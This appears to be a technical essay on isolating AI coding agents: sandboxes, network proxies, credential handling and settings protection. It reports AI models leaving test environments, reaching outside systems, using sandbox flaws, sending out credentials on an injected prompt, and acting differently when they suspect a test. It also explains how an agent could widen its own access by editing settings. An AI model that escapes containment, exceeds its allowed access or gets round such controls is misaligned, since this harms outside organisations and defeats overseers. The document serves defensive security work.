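Running the agent loop, the program that communicates with the model and carries out its requests, inside the virtual machine also made Cowork unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic therefore moved the loop onto the host and kept only code execution inside the machine. Anthropic says this had minimal effect on security, since the machine still confines the code. But it also tells administrators that the loop itself reads and writes files in the connected folders, under permission checks in the application. A mistake in those checks would matter more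 than before, because the virtual machine no longer contains the loop.

Users then objected to the virtual machine's effect on their disk space, battery and performance, and to work stopping when they closed the laptop, according to Anthropic's Felix Rieseberg, quoted in *A quote from Felix Rieseberg* (Willison, 2026). The version of Cowork announced in October 2026 runs the machine in the cloud, with a separate sandbox for each session. When the code needs a file from the user's computer, the desktop app fetches it. Anthropic still lists both local and cloud sessions for its Team and Enterprise plans.

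Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives each agent its own small virtual machine on the user's computer. The agent can have full administrator rights inside it, because Docker relies on the hypervisor to protect the host. Each virtual machine also has its own copy of Docker, so the agent can build and run containers, which it could not do in Claude Code's sandbox. It can do so without touching the containers on the host.

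How much this protects the user's project depends on how the user shares it:

- With a direct connection, the agent edits the real files, and its changes appear on the host immediately.
- In clone mode, the agent can read the original project but edits a private copy. Nothing reaches the host until the user fetches the changes.
- With no connection, the agent works only on files inside the virtual machine.

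The command that most users would type first, `sbx run`, connects the sandbox directly to the current folder. Docker says that no boundary then separates the agent's edits from the host's files. This matters even if the user trusts the rest of the barrier, because some project files run code later. A build file runs at the next build, and certain hidden files run when the user saves a version of the project with Git. Git's usual list of changes does not show those hidden files. Docker advises users to treat everything the agent has touched as the work of an untrusted contributor and to review it before running it.

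Clone mode prevents unwanted changes, but the agent can still read every file in the project folder, including password files that the user has set Git to ignore.

Shared folders also need careful path checks. A file name inside an approved folder may be a link to a file elsewhere, so the software has to follow the link before it checks the location. Anthropic warns anyone building something like Cowork about this problem. Docker reports a related gap for hard links, which give one file two equally valid names. If one name is in a directly connected folder, the agent can change the file, even if the other name is in a private location.

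### One build script under different rules

Suppose a user asks an agent to build a website from a downloaded project. The project's build script tries to write the finished pages to the project folder, then to write a file to the user's home folder, and finally to read the user's private key for logging in to other computers. The script continues after errors, and the user has added no special rules.

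| Step | Codex, read-only | Codex, workspace-write | Claude Code, defaults (sandbox off) | Claude Code, sandbox on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start the script | Needs approval | Starts without a prompt | Needs approval | Starts without a prompt |
| Write to the project | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Write to the home folder | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Read the private key | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

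The read-only column shows what happens if the script runs inside the sandbox. If the user approves running the script outside it, every step succeeds. In workspace-write mode, Codex can ask for permission to write to the home folder after the sandbox blocks the attempt. Claude Code can do the same when its sandbox is on.

With Claude Code's defaults, the approval prompt at the start is the only protection. The user sees the command that starts the script, but has to open the script to find the other two steps. Once the user approves it, the script has the same access as the user.

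The last row is the same everywhere because these sandboxes restrict writing much more than reading. Compilers and other tools read files from all over the disk, so blocking those reads would break ordinary work. But letting the script read a private key is dangerous even if it can't alter the key. Network rules may stop the script from sending the key directly to a stranger. They don't stop it from printing the key, and Claude Code and Codex pass a command's output to the model, which runs on the company's servers or another provider's.

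Both products let users close this gap. OpenAI gives an example permission profile that denies access to the whole disk except the project folder and a minimal set of system files that tools need. Claude Code has a setting that blocks commands from reading the home folder and other places that hold user files. Users can also list individual files to protect, and they have to list credential files themselves because Anthropic supplies no built-in list of them.

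A virtual machine changes the outcome without any such list. In Docker's product, the write to the home folder succeeds, but it lands in the virtual machine's own home folder, which disappears when the user deletes the machine. The private key is not there to read unless the user has shared the folder that holds it. (By default, the code may still be able to ask the host to sign something with the key.)

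### What process sandboxes leave uncovered

The sandbox in Claude Code covers shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading files, editing files and fetching web pages run outside the sandbox, and permission rules limit them instead. Blocking sandboxed commands from reading a file therefore doesn't stop the built-in reading tool from opening it.

When the sandbox is off, a rule that stops Claude Code's reading tool from opening a key does not stop a shell command from printing it, according to the UT Austin slides. When the sandbox is on, Claude Code adds such rules to the sandbox's restrictions, so they also apply to shell commands. The University of Vermont advises administrators to set these rules centrally for files that Claude should never touch, because users cannot override central rules.

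Several helper programs also run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. They include hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments, and local MCP servers, which connect an agent to other software through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. A user may also exempt a program that does not work inside the sandbox. The exemption then covers everything the program can do, including tasks the user did not have in mind.

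Screen control is harder to confine. When Claude opens apps and moves the pointer, it works on the user's real desktop, and the user approves each app. A process sandbox around Claude would not limit what an approved app can open, because the app runs as a separate process with its own permissions. OpenAI's permission profiles for Codex likewise don't cover MCP servers, connected apps or screen control, which have separate controls.

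Anthropic says the sandbox for shell commands alone is not enough for running Claude Code unattended. It recommends putting the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or Anthropic's sandbox runtime, so that the file tools, hooks and local MCP servers are isolated too. The runtime is a separate tool that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to everything Claude Code starts. It is still a test version, and it takes more setup than the built-in sandbox because it must let Claude Code write its settings and contact its model.

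### What a company's security software can no longer see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches employees' computers for signs of an attack. This software can observe commands in a process sandbox because they run as ordinary processes on the host, but a virtual machine appears to it as a single process whose contents it cannot inspect. Companies evaluating Cowork complained about this, and Anthropic confirms the limitation. EDR software also cannot observe cloud sessions, since those do not run on the company's computers.

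Anthropic lets administrators export event logs but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring. Logs can help investigators reconstruct what an agent did, but endpoint detection and response (EDR) software might have stopped the agent as it acted. The logs also come from the product under investigation, whereas EDR software keeps its own record.

Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, a security assessment, called the lack of central records its most critical concern. At the time, Cowork's activity did not appear in Anthropic's audit logs or in its Compliance API, which organisations use to retrieve usage records. Anthropic has since added Cowork to the Compliance API, which fixes much of the record-keeping problem but does not restore live monitoring. A company that insists on monitoring every process can run the agent in a process sandbox on the host, but the agent's code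 then shares a kernel with everything else on the employee's computer.

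## Network access and credentials inside a sandbox

A sandbox that lets code read a private key depends on its network rules to keep the key from leaving. *SideKernel* (2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on macOS, distinguishes two boundaries. One protects the host computer from code inside the sandbox, and the other keeps data inside the sandbox from being sent out. The second should also stop a hijacked agent from using the sandbox to attack other people's computers.

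### Why file limits and network limits need each other

If a sandbox restricts file access but not network access, code inside it cannot damage the user's home folder, but it can send anything it can read to any address on the internet.

If a sandbox restricts network access but not file access, the code inside it cannot contact an unapproved server directly. But it can alter a file that the computer will later run outside the sandbox, such as the script that runs whenever the user opens a terminal. That script then runs with the user's full network access.

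Claude Code lets users turn off the file limits while keeping the network limits. Anthropic warns that a command could then edit Claude Code's settings and have wider access the next time it runs. For this reason, a downloaded project cannot turn off the file limits through its own settings. When the limits are on, commands cannot write to Claude Code's settings files, even inside the project folder, and users cannot exempt individual settings files.

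### How a proxy decides where code may connect

Egress control restricts where code inside a sandbox may send data. It usually relies on a proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. The proxy runs outside the sandbox, where the code cannot alter it, and the sandbox blocks every other route to the network.

When a sandboxed command in Claude Code needs to download a package, the connection goes through several steps:

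1. The command asks the proxy to connect to a host by name.
2. The proxy compares the name with a list of denied hosts and an allowlist, which starts empty.
3. If the name is on neither list, the user normally decides whether to allow it, for the session or permanently. An administrator can replace this question with an automatic refusal.
4. The proxy looks up the network address behind an allowed name, and refuses to connect if the name leads only to the user's own computer or to certain other local addresses.

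The last step, checking the address, is needed because whoever owns a domain name decides which address it leads to. An approved name could lead back to a private service on the user's machine, or to the address where cloud servers get their own credentials. Anthropic added this check only recently, and earlier versions of the proxy connected to whatever address the name led to.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) describes a design for running agents on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers. The design blocks all traffic by default and usually gives sandboxes no outside access. The paper explains that allowlists contain domain names because the IP addresses of outside services keep changing.

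Some programs, including most database drivers, ignore the proxy and try to connect directly. These programs fail in Claude Code's sandbox even if the user has allowed the host. The user can run such a program outside the sandbox, but this removes the file limits as well as the network limits.

OpenAI (2026) describes a network policy for its staff's use of Codex that allows expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. The sample settings block Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. OpenAI also lets a second model approve many requests to cross the sandbox's boundary. This interrupts people less often, but the boundary is only as reliable as that model for the requests it handles.

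### What the proxy can see

Most internet traffic is encrypted. A program typically has the proxy open a connection to a host, then encrypts everything it sends through that connection. The proxy receives the host's name but cannot read which page the program requested, which account it used or what it uploaded.

The proxy also gets the host's name from the code it is supposed to restrict. Anthropic warns that code might use an approved name to reach an unlisted host. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026), an open-source sandbox for agents, partly addresses this problem. The first message of an encrypted connection usually includes the site's name in readable form, and Ghosh's proxy checks that this matches the name the program asked for. The proxy refuses connections that hide the name, but it still cannot read the rest of the encrypted traffic.

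A proxy has to decrypt the traffic to read the rest, then encrypt it again before sending it on. Programs in the sandbox must then accept the proxy's certificate in place of the website's.

| | Proxy that passes encrypted traffic through | Proxy that decrypts it |
|---|---|---|
| Can see | The host's name and port | The whole request and reply |
| Can refuse | A destination | A particular action, account or file |
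| Can add a credential | No | Yes |
| Main weakness | It may have to trust the name it receives | It holds private data in readable form |

A flaw in a decrypting proxy could expose every password that passes through it. Ghosh reduces this risk by normally decrypting only traffic to hosts that need a stored credential, and by making the proxy's certificates valid only for those hosts. Decrypting proxies can also break requests to Amazon's cloud services, which carry a signature calculated from their contents. A proxy that changes one of these requests has to sign it again. Claude Code's proxy can do this for ordinary requests but not for streaming uploads, which fail.

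Reading a request does not reveal whether it is harmful. Ghosh's proxy searches for known credentials in several common encodings, but code could disguise a credential in some other way. Most private data is even harder to recognise, because a household budget or a draft contract has no fixed value to search for. Anthropic built Claude Code's experimental decryption feature so that the proxy could insert credentials, and the feature does not filter content.

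### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

Since network limits have gaps, it helps if the sandbox contains nothing worth stealing, such as credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that prove identity to a service). Docker's *Credentials* describes an arrangement like that of OpenSSH's monitor. Code in the sandbox can ask the host to sign with a user's SSH key but cannot read or copy the key.

Many services require the credential itself in each request, so a signature is not enough. A credential proxy keeps the credential out of the sandbox by adding it after the request has left. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a setup in which the sandbox holds only a stand-in value, and a proxy on the host replaces it with the real key.

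Claude Code on the web runs each session in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that Git logs in to a proxy with a limited credential made for that purpose. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the requested Git operation before attaching the user's real GitHub token. Someone who stole the limited credential would not have the token.

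The proxy originally let Git upload changes only to the branch (a separate line of work in a project) configured for the session. According to Anthropic's current documentation, it still blocks branch deletion but no longer limits which branches an upload can change, so project owners have to set that limit on GitHub. The proxy allows requests to GitHub's main programming interface only for projects attached to the session. It blocks a second interface, GraphQL, entirely, which stops some common GitHub commands from working.

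A hijacked agent therefore cannot steal the token, but it may be able to use it to change an unprotected branch. Other credential proxies have the same limitation. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), a design for healthcare, an attacker who takes over an agent can use the proxy but cannot see the keys behind it. The proxy limits the number, size and destination of requests, which should reduce the harm.

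*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested a similar product, a vault that makes authenticated requests for agents. The agent completed its requests without holding a reusable key, and unrelated sites received no keys. All the requests to outside services were read-only, so the test shows little about what a hijacked agent could do through the vault. The paper lists deciding which actions to authorise as one of the remaining problems.

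Claude Code can also hide credentials from commands on the user's own computer, but two of the defaults are risky. The proxy inserts a credential in requests to every host on the allowlist unless the user names the hosts that should receive it. If the user gives a pattern for finding the secret in a file and the pattern matches nothing, commands can generally read the real file. A fail-safe default would block the file, and Anthropic recommends blocking it when the pattern might miss the secret.

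Until recently, Claude Code's cloud sessions had nowhere safe to keep keys for services other than GitHub, and an earlier version of Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* warned users not to add any. Users can now store a key with a list of hosts, and a proxy adds it to requests after they leave the virtual machine. Storing a key also generally makes its hosts reachable, even if the session's network rules would otherwise block them, so users may extend the allowlist without realising it.

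### Limited tokens and early removal

If code in the sandbox must hold a credential, developers can make that credential less valuable. The first version of Claude Cowork kept the user's login in the host computer's password store and gave the virtual machine a token with fewer permissions. The token was meant for one session and could be cancelled without logging the user out. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends a similarly narrow key for developers who run agents in their own environments. Code written by the agent can read this key but can use it only to connect an environment to OpenAI's service.

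*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) extends the idea to agents that pass tasks to other agents. At each handover, a small program called a broker issues a new short-lived token with the same permissions as the previous one or fewer. The broker uses no model and is about 160 lines long, which is short enough to inspect easily. It blocked all four threats in the test, including token theft and a hijacked helper agent. All four had succeeded without it, but the test covered only threats the designers had chosen.

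OpenAI's *Cloud environments* describes two phases in Codex cloud, which runs the company's programming agent on OpenAI's servers. First, a setup script installs what the project needs and can use the internet and the user's secrets. The system then removes the secrets and starts the agent, which has no internet access by default.

Removing secrets after setup, before the agent starts, is simpler than using a credential proxy because nothing has to judge the agent's requests. But the agent cannot do any task that needs one of those secrets, such as testing the project against a private service. The secrets are also exposed during setup, when a harmful package's installation script could read them and send them out. Removal covers only what the user has stored as a secret. Ordinary environment variables stay available throughout the task, and a setup script that saves a secret to a file might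 leave a copy behind.

### The February 2026 exercise

In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee asking for help running something and included a prompt ready to paste into Claude Code. One step in the prompt told Claude to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside server. Claude Code sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

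All 25 runs used the same prompt, so 96% is not a general failure rate for Claude Code. It does show that the one success was not due to chance, which matters because an attacker needs only one prompt that works.

The instruction came from the user, so there was no reason for it to trigger the model's safeguards. Anthropic thinks a human contractor given the same script would have done the same as the model. A wary contractor might have asked why a routine task needed the credentials file, but a company cannot count on that. Asking the employee to approve each step probably would not have helped much either, since the employee already believed the task was harmless.

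A file limit would have made the credentials unreadable, and a network limit would have blocked the connection to the outside server. Either would have stopped this theft, whether or not the employee or the model detected it. Using both also protects against a mistake in one, such as a credentials file that nobody thought to block.

Claude Code's current defaults would not reliably provide this protection. Even with the sandbox on, credential files remain readable and the user can normally approve new servers. In this case, the researcher had deceived the user. To stop the theft without relying on the user, an administrator would have to make the sandbox mandatory and have the proxy automatically refuse unlisted servers.

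After the exercise, the team shared the prompt in the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. The team then added a marker to the conversation so they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

### When permitted actions are enough for harm

The case for limiting an agent's permissions rests partly on the premise that a harmful act requires a permission. One objection is that the permissions an agent needs for its job may already be enough to cause serious harm, in which case an attacker doesn't need to break the sandbox.

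Claude Cowork's network allowlist had to include Anthropic's API, because Cowork cannot work without it. An outsider reported that files from the user's folder could be sent through this approved destination to someone else's Anthropic account. This was possible even though every part of the sandbox worked as designed, because the proxy checked where each request was going but not whose account it was for.

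Anthropic fixed this with a second proxy, which inspects traffic to the API and passes only requests that carry the token issued to that virtual machine, so requests for any other account now fail. The proxy also blocks requests that would make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere.

Anthropic placed this proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish Cowork requests from those of any other customer. That is a good reason not to put the check on the servers, but the proxy could still run on the host computer, as Ghosh's does. Code that gained full control of the virtual machine could presumably interfere with a proxy inside it more easily than with one on the host.

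The failure was in a component Anthropic had built itself, not in the established isolation software around it. Credential proxies are often custom software too, and they can be large. The part of Ghosh's system that handles network traffic and secrets has about 4,600 lines of code, roughly five times as many as OpenSSH's original monitor. Automated tests with malformed input found nine flaws in the system as a whole, and Ghosh reports that all nine have been fixed.

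Anthropic used to think of an allowlist as a filter on destinations, but it now describes each entry as a "capability grant", meaning that it grants everything the destination can do. For example, if a user allows a code-hosting site so that an agent can download a library, the agent may also be able to publish files, post comments and create projects there. An entry that covers every address under a company's domain grants even more.

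Designers can reduce the risk by granting narrower permissions. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* advises users to allow only the domains and types of request that a task needs. For example, a rule might let an agent retrieve pages from a site but not submit anything to it. The code still controls the text of each request, however, and can use it to send out a small amount of data.

The files in the Cowork case left through a permission, so the case does not refute the premise. The permission to contact Anthropic's API allowed uploads to any account, which was more than the product needed, and the fix narrowed it to roughly what the product did need. The objection therefore applies more to an overly broad permission than to limiting permissions at all.

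Some harmful actions are hard to separate from useful ones. An agent allowed to send a user's code to a colleague can send the wrong code. An agent also has to send text to its model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this connection may let data out of a cloud session even when the user has turned network access off. Ghosh says that his system controls which hosts an agent may contact but does not check what the agent sends them.

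*Names Are Not Objects* (2026) tested which attacks still succeed after the other gaps are closed. All 74 of its attacks on coding agents succeeded without a defence, and a sandbox around the agent's commands stopped 18. The paper's full system blocked 58 and referred another 14 for review. The remaining two succeeded in sending data out, and scanning for suspicious patterns could not have stopped either. The researchers included these two to show the method's limit, so two in 74 does not estimate how often such attacks would work in practice.

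Even with tight permissions, an agent that reads confidential files and sends messages to outsiders may still be able to do very serious damage.

### What tighter limits cost

Shorter allowlists and narrower permissions also stop agents from doing some legitimate work. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 12 coding agents on 89 tasks. Under its strictest policy, which combined a network allowlist, mostly read-only files and no administrator rights, the agents' success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks were impossible because they required something the policy forbade.

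The network allowlist may account for only a small part of the drop in success rates. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, running in Codex, succeeded in 71.9% of trials without restrictions, 56.6% with only its administrator rights removed, and 53.9% under the full policy. For xAI's Grok 4.5, running in xAI's own agent program, the rates were 82.0%, 73.0% and 74.9%. With three trials per task, the small differences between the last two conditions could be chance. But the cost of running Grok on the whole set rose each time, from $46 to $82 to $123.

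The agents in this experiment received no explanation of the limits and saw them only as errors. Claude Code reports to the model which host the proxy refused, so an agent can ask for access or try another approach. This might prevent some of the wasted effort, though Davidovich and colleagues did not test it.

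## How well isolation holds against capable models

Tighter limits on a model's permissions are worth their drawbacks only if a system outside the model can enforce them. That system is software, and language models have become very good at finding mistakes in software.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published security flaws in an Anthropic benchmark. (According to Anthropic, Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, but organisations must apply to use it because it lacks some of Fable's safeguards.) Mythos may have read about some of these flaws in training, but it also finds new ones. An unnamed security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found.

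Defenders can also use models to find bugs. Mozilla has spent the year searching its Firefox browser with successive Claude models, and each round left fewer and subtler bugs. Even so, Mythos 5.2 did roughly twice as well as Mythos 5.1 on Mozilla's measures of discovery. Sandbox developers can probably also expect each new model to find flaws that the last one missed.

Models have also got past boundaries in practice. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models left their test environment during an evaluation in July 2026 and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox flaw to read files outside its environment, a much smaller incident that Anthropic rated low severity.

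In its technical report on the July incident, OpenAI still calls least privilege, isolation and strong authentication vital. It also concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust.

### Supporting services are part of the boundary

Code in a sandbox without internet access usually still needs some things from outside, which it gets from shared services on the company's network. Suppose sandboxed code that plans delivery routes can contact only an internal street map service, which has internet access so that it can download missing maps. If a flaw lets the code take control of the map service, the code gains internet access too, even though the sandbox itself still works as intended.

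Like OpenSSH's monitor, the map service holds a permission that the untrusted code lacks and uses it on request. But its developers may have thought of it as a convenience for colleagues. It could have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, accept many kinds of request and trust every caller on the network. The boundary depends on all of that code, and on the code of every service that the map service can reach. If a sandbox can contact five services and each of those can contact five more, up to thirty services are within reach.

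OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. The workloads (running jobs) in its evaluation had no direct internet access, but this was not enough to isolate them when they could reach shared services, cloud infrastructure or private network links that led outside.

### One credential for many workloads

Sharing a credential among many workloads increases the damage an attacker can do by taking over any one of them. Suppose a company runs 200 jobs, each of which needs one folder in a shared store and has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of being taken over. If each job has its own credential, the company loses an average of 0.2 folders a year. If all the jobs share a credential that opens every folder, each job is no easier to take over, but an attacker who takes over any one of them gets all 200 folders. The chance of at least one takeover in a year is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%, so the average loss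 is about 36 folders a year, roughly 180 times as many.

A shared credential also slows the response to a misbehaving job, because cancelling it stops all 200 jobs and the people in charge may hesitate to do that. The store's logs may show the same identity for every job, which makes it hard to tell which one misbehaved. Claude Cowork's separate session tokens avoid both problems.

Based on the July incident, the security company Rapid7 advises against giving data-processing jobs broad cloud credentials. It also recommends separating the jobs so that an attacker who takes over one does not gain control of the surrounding environment.

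### When a second layer helps

Defence in depth means protecting something with several layers, so that an attacker who gets through one still has to get through another. If two independent layers each fail once in 100 attempts, both fail together once in 10,000.

The calculation depends on the word "independent". Two layers may run on the same kernel, or an administrator may control both from the same account, and one mistake there can defeat both. If each layer fails at rate *p*, and a shared cause defeats both at rate *s*, the rate at which both fail is *s* + (*p* − *s*)² / (1 − *s*). With *p* at 1 in 100, even an occasional shared cause makes a large difference:

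| Share of each layer's failures that come from a shared cause | Both layers fail | Improvement over one layer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| One in ten | About 1 in 925 | About 9 times |
| Half | About 1 in 200 | About 2 times |
| All | 1 in 100 | None |

These numbers are only illustrations. An agent that has found a real software flaw may be able to exploit it every time, so its attempts are not like separate rolls of the dice.

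The calculation also assumes that both layers must fail in the same attempt. An agent that gets through the first layer and stays there can keep trying the second, so it would need about 200 attempts on average, 100 for each layer, instead of 10,000. OpenAI's argument that attackers must get around several independent controls simultaneously holds only if somebody notices the first failure and repairs it in time. Much of the second layer's value therefore depends on monitoring.

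Dempsey (2026), in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure*, recommends testing whether persistent agents can turn isolated weaknesses into a wider breach. Dempsey also recommends collecting logs centrally, because behaviour that seems harmless in one run may look suspicious when compared with several others.

Security layers of different kinds are less likely to fail for the same reason. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a model approves commands instead of the user. Anthropic says this model misses about 17% of the actions in which Claude oversteps its task and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. That miss rate would make it a poor boundary on its own, and Anthropic does not offer it as a substitute for a sandbox. But because the model fails by misjudging commands and a sandbox fails through flaws in its code or rules, the two together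 may protect better than two sandboxes built on the same kernel.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI tests its models' hacking skills without the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products, so the test environment has to provide more of the protection. The design OpenAI announced after the incident assumes an attacker may take over any single workload, service or machine, possibly through a previously unknown flaw. Parts of the design were still being built when the report came out.

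OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. Two separate layers of network restrictions, one at the sandbox and one in the infrastructure of the cluster (a group of connected computers), limit which internal and external services the code can reach. High-risk workloads may not reach the internet, even indirectly, but they can use a service that provides stored copies of internet material when a task needs it. OpenAI allows other research workloads to fetch live pages through the same service case by case. Stored copies are safer because a live request can carry data out of the company's network.

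Further controls aim to stop workloads and compromised services from changing their own network limits or opening new routes out. Otherwise, an agent that gained administrator rights on a machine might be able to switch off both network layers, so the layers would share a cause of failure. Claude Code applies the same rule on a smaller scale by preventing sandboxed commands from editing its settings.

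OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that high-risk workloads can still reach. This may be the hardest change to complete, because researchers depend on these services and each has its own features and flaws.

A correct design can still develop gaps later. OpenAI notes that these often come from human error, or from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks. It is therefore building tools that use its own models to attack its research environments regularly, and it plans to make this testing continuous. If a gap opens at a random time and the next test finds it, the gap lasts six months on average with yearly tests and half a day with daily ones. But if a test finds nothing, the testing model may not have been good enough to find a gap that exists.

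The remaining changes concern detection and shutdown. OpenAI is adding sensors to its machines and setting up decoys that should raise an alarm if anything touches them. It is also developing tools to stop all evaluations of a given type at once. The most severe alerts now go to staff on call around the clock. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. It is also working on a way to stop evaluations automatically if nobody responds. Stopping when in doubt is in keeping with Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle.

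OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, though the company made this estimate knowing what had happened. An agent that acts every five seconds can also take 360 actions before the thirty-minute deadline, so faster shutdown cannot replace the barriers.

### A test in a weakened sandbox

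The harm from a flaw in a sandbox depends partly on how often models exploit it. Anthropic tested this in a sandbox that it had deliberately weakened. According to Pogorelec, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large and probably reflects a real change in behaviour. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is only two scenarios in a thousand, which is too small to rank the two newer models.

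The test measures a model's tendency to use an opening that exists. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) likewise describes the result as a lower tendency to escape. The test does not measure how hard a properly built sandbox is to break, and Mythos 5.2 is better at finding flaws than its predecessors. It also does not estimate the escape rate in ordinary use, where openings are presumably rarer, or for an agent that an attacker is steering. A rate of 3.1% is still high for a security boundary, since an agent that met such openings in a thousand tasks would use about 31 of them.

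Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. In a separate audit of the model's internal workings, Anthropic found signs in 43% of transcripts that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a choice, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 (cheema, 2026). In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Until somebody measures that, the 3.1% could be too low.

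### Failed isolation or incomplete isolation

Experts disagree about how much the July incident changes. An expert panel at SANS, a security training organisation, could not agree on it.

One view is that isolation failed. OpenAI used several measures to isolate the models, but the models got past them partly through unknown flaws in supporting software, which an administrator cannot fix by changing settings. The sandbox flaw that Mythos 5.1 used also supports this view.

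The other view is that the isolation was incomplete or wrongly configured. OpenAI's workloads could reach services that led outside, and many of the measures the company has since announced, such as virtual machines and tighter network rules, are established practice. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), an article sponsored by the security company Escape, reports that agents escaped from misconfigured containers but never from hardened ones in the tests.

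Incidents at other organisations fit the second view better. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. Anthropic identified three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the internet access in all four to a misconfiguration. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

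In another test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately enabled internet access, a practice it has since ended. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. These cases provide considerable evidence about how models behave with an open connection, but almost none about the strength of a sandbox.

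The disagreement over the OpenAI incident is largely about where the boundary lies. If the boundary includes every service the code can reach, it had unknown flaws and failed, but if it is only the sandbox, it was incomplete. Either way, a system outside the model can still enforce permissions, but only as reliably as the weakest part the model can reach.

The second view is more hopeful, because correcting a configuration is easier than inventing a stronger barrier. But it is hard to be sure that a configuration is correct. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. The search missed a set of tests that also had access, and Anthropic noticed the omission only while preparing transcripts for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. One of the missed tests contained the fourth incident, which had happened in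 January 2026 and was discovered in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic found that the established components in its own products, such as hypervisors, seccomp and gVisor, had held, while the parts it had built around them had flaws. The clearest example is the proxy that let files leave Cowork through an approved destination. This is unsurprising because the established components are older, but developers cannot avoid custom parts altogether. A hypervisor can keep code away from the host's files, but it has no information about which Anthropic account a Cowork session belongs to, so checking that required custom code.

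A supporting service may have run for years without anyone attacking it from inside a sandbox, so its age is weak evidence that it would withstand a hostile agent. Established isolation software has a more relevant record, but mostly against human attackers, who may not have searched for flaws as persistently as the newest models can.

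## Settings changes as privileged actions

An agent can bypass isolation software without exploiting a flaw in it if the agent can edit the file that defines what to isolate. That file is often a few lines of text in the same folder as the user's work, and an agent could change it with the same tool it uses to correct a spelling mistake.

### What a setting controls

A programming agent's settings determine what its sandbox permits, when it must ask for approval, and which programs start automatically. Suppose an agent may write only to the project folder, but a settings file in that folder lists the places where it may write. The agent can add the user's home folder to the list. Because it can give itself any access the settings file can grant, its only fixed limits are those that a separate system imposes, such as a virtual machine around the whole program.

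A setting that turns off approvals affects every action that follows, whereas a bad edit to a report damages only that report. A prompt injection that changes such a setting therefore only has to work once. According to Anthropic, Claude Code watches its settings files and immediately applies most edits to the running session, including edits to permissions and hooks. This lets a user adjust a rule in the middle of a task, but a hijacked agent could do the same if it could write to the file.

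People also change settings without realizing it. When Claude Code asks to run a command and the user answers "Yes, and don't ask again", it saves the answer as a rule in a settings file. The rule usually covers the whole project, even if the user was working in one subfolder. In the VS Code editor, the user can also save the rule to the project's shared settings, where it applies to colleagues too.

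### Where data ends and configuration begins

To protect settings, a designer has to decide which files count as settings. What reads a file is a better guide than its format, because settings and ordinary documents are both often plain text. Configuration is anything that a program outside the model reads to decide what to permit, when to ask, or what to start, and everything else is data. For example, a list of web addresses is data in an essay about network security but configuration in the file where a sandbox looks up its allowed destinations.

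Many projects include a file of start-up commands, which an editor or agent runs when someone opens the project. This file counts as configuration because a program acts on it, even though a developer may have good reasons to ask an agent to edit it. Applied strictly, this test would also cover build scripts and eventually most of the source code, since somebody will run that too, and an agent that needed approval for every line would be impractical.

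Editing a settings file is a privileged action when it gives the agent access it didn't already have. If the file's start-up commands run inside the agent's own sandbox, the edit adds no access, because the agent could have run them itself. If they run outside it with the user's full access, as Claude Code's hooks do, the agent can use the edit to gain that access. Editing a build script may or may not be privileged, depending on where the user runs the build. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* tells users to check "executable configuration" before trusting a project, and gives tasks, hooks and the commands that start MCP servers as examples.

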